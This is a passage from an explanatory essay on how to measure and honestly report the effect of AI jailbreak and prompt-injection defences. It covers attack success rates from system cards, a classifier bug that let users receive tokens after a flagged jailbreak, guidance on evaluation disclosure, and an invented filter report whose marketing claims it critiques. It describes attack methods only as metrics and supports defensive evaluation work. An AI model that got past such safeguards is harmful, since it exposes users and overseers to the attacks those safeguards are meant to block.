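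The card for the next model, Opus 4.6, reports results for different numbers of attempts, with and without safeguards. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The reduction is 21.5 points, or 27% in relative terms, far less than the 83% for Opus 4.5 in the browser. The model, the task and the way of counting attempts all differ, so neither figure measures the benefit of Anthropic's safeguards in general. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed every time even without safeguards, so they could not reduce its success rate further.

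Some newer comparisons don't isolate the effect of the defence. SC Media reports that automated attacks in cybersecurity tasks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. These are different models, so the 51-point gap combines the effects of the model and its safeguards. The later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 may provide a better baseline, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as one model released with two levels of safeguards. Attacking both in the same way would isolate the effect of the difference in safeguards, although Mythos isn't completely undefended.

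### Real customers and secret attacks

Running a defence live reveals problems that a laboratory test would probably miss. During the red-teaming of the first Constitutional Classifiers, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards. A test that scored only whether the classifier flagged the answer would have counted this as a success for the defence.

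Developers can also see how a safeguard affects ordinary users, but claims about those effects need wording as careful as claims about attacks. Fable 5 hands some sensitive questions to a less capable model in what Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an 85% cut in biology-related fallbacks. The benefit to users depends on how common these fallbacks were. SecurityWeek cites early data in which at least 95% of sessions had no fallback of any kind. If that still held, biology fallbacks affected at most 5% of sessions, and the update improved at most about 4% of sessions. Judging the update's effect on safety would also require the attack success rate before and after it.

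Developers usually withhold the attack prompts, for good reasons, so outsiders cannot check whether the prompts were harmful, varied or out of date. They also tend to test only one trained safeguard, which supports a claim about that product but not about the method behind it.

The lack of independent replication is the hardest gap to fill. Ulurmak and Kurban seem right to treat a system card as authoritative about the developer's own test procedure, but not as independent evidence of how safe a model is compared with others. Outsiders can still review the documents, as Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* does by comparing reporting practices in cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Such a review can find that a percentage was reported without its denominator, but it can't confirm that the percentage is correct.

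### What existing guidance asks for

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Canada's industry department (ISED), lists the minimum information to report for any evaluation. Evaluators should state the evaluation's purpose, the situation it represents, the method, the exact system and settings, the limitations, the statistical uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. They should also say whether and how people checked the automated scores.

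The guidance recommends confidence intervals in almost every report, and gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with an interval of 74% to 89%. It also suggests that if two models' intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to prefer either, but overlap is only a rough warning. If a second model gets the same 83 questions right and seven more, the intervals still overlap (74% to 89% and 83% to 94%), but an exact McNemar test on the same questions gives a p-value of 0.016. For a defence, the relevant interval is therefore the one for the difference from the no-defence baseline.

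ISED proposes three levels of disclosure because some details are dangerous to publish: one for the public, one for trusted bodies such as governments, and one for the developer. Even the public version should describe how the evaluators built and checked a secret dataset. By the same reasoning, keeping jailbreaks secret doesn't justify omitting the undefended model's score. A developer can also publish how many jailbreaks there were, how many attempts each target received and what the attackers knew, without revealing the prompts.

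The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to always score every system the same way, but allows prompts to differ if the aim is to find out what each system can do at its best. This distinction carries over well to defences, because an attacker who starts afresh against each system is varying the prompts for that purpose. The Network also asks evaluators to record every change they make while refining a test, with the reason for it and its effect on the results.

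*Audit Cards* (2025) also proposes reporting who the testers were, the scope and methods of their evaluation, their access and resources, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. None of this guidance was written specifically for defences, so a report on a defence also has to give the undefended score, the attacker's effort against each system and the loss of utility.

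### A model report, with invented numbers

Suppose the company with the document filter tests it again, this time against a stronger attacker. All figures here are invented. In the first test, which used 200 ready-made hidden instructions, the filter cut the attack success rate from 40% to 10%.

| Measure | No filter | With filter | Change (95% interval) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, adaptive attack, up to 20 tries | 60% | 40% | 20 points lower (12 to 28) | 33% lower |
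| ASR, ready-made instructions, one try | 40% | 10% | 30 points lower (23 to 36) | 75% lower |
| Harmless questions answered correctly | 90% | 80% | 10 points lower (7 to 13) | 11% lower |
| Harmless documents flagged | 0%, by construction | 6% | 6 points higher (4 to 8) | Undefined |
| ASR, adaptive attack, up to 200 tries | Not run | 55% | Unknown | Unknown |

The text beside the table could read as follows:

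> Testers attacked version 3.2 of the assistant with and without the filter, using 400 goals that were not used to develop the filter. An automated attacker that knew how the filter works developed new instructions against each system, with up to 20 tries per goal. It succeeded on 60% of goals without the filter and 40% with it. The 60% is the mean of five repeats of the attack (range 58% to 62%), and the 40% is the mean for five separately trained filters (33%, 36%, 40%, 44% and 47%). The interval covers variation between runs and between goals, but not other assistants or other attacks. When the filter rewrote text without being told to remove commands, the attack succeeded on 52% of goals, so that instruction accounts for 12 of the 20 points. The filter also reduced the share of 500 harmless questions that the assistant answered correctly from 90% to 80%. Two reviewers, who did not know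 which system had produced each output, labelled 200 outputs from each. By their labels, the judge caught 96% of successful attacks without the filter and 95% with it, and wrongly flagged 2% of failed attacks in both cases. Correcting for these errors would raise the reduction to about 21 points. The testers ran the 200-try attack only on the filtered assistant, so that row cannot show a benefit. The second row comes from the first test, on 200 documents. Its 10% is the mean of five runs, and its interval covers variation between documents but not between runs. The company that sells the filter paid for the tests.

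The main interval combines a standard error of 2.6 points between runs with an assumed standard error of 2.3 points between goals. The combined standard error is 3.5 points, which is multiplied by 2.14 instead of 1.96 because there are so few runs.

From the same tests, the company's marketing department might write:

> Extensive testing shows that our filter stops 94% of prompt injections, an 85% improvement over leading assistants. It keeps AI assistants safe without affecting performance.

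| Wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Extensive testing" | It gives no number of goals, tries or runs, no interval and no check on the judge. |
| "stops 94%" | This is the best of five runs in the first test, whose average was 90%. Without the filter, 60% of those attacks failed anyway. |
| "prompt injections" | The figure covers ready-made instructions with one try. An attacker who knew about the filter succeeded on 40% of goals. |
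| "an 85% improvement" | This is the relative fall from 40% to 6%, without either rate. |
| "over leading assistants" | The only baseline was the company's own assistant. Nobody tested a rival. |
| "keeps AI assistants safe" | The tests covered one version of one assistant and one kind of attack. |
| "without affecting performance" | The assistant got 10 points worse at answering harmless questions. |

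If the company has room for only one sentence, it could write, "An attacker who knew about the filter and had 20 tries succeeded on 40% of goals, compared with 60% without the filter, and the assistant answered 80% of harmless questions correctly, down from 90%."
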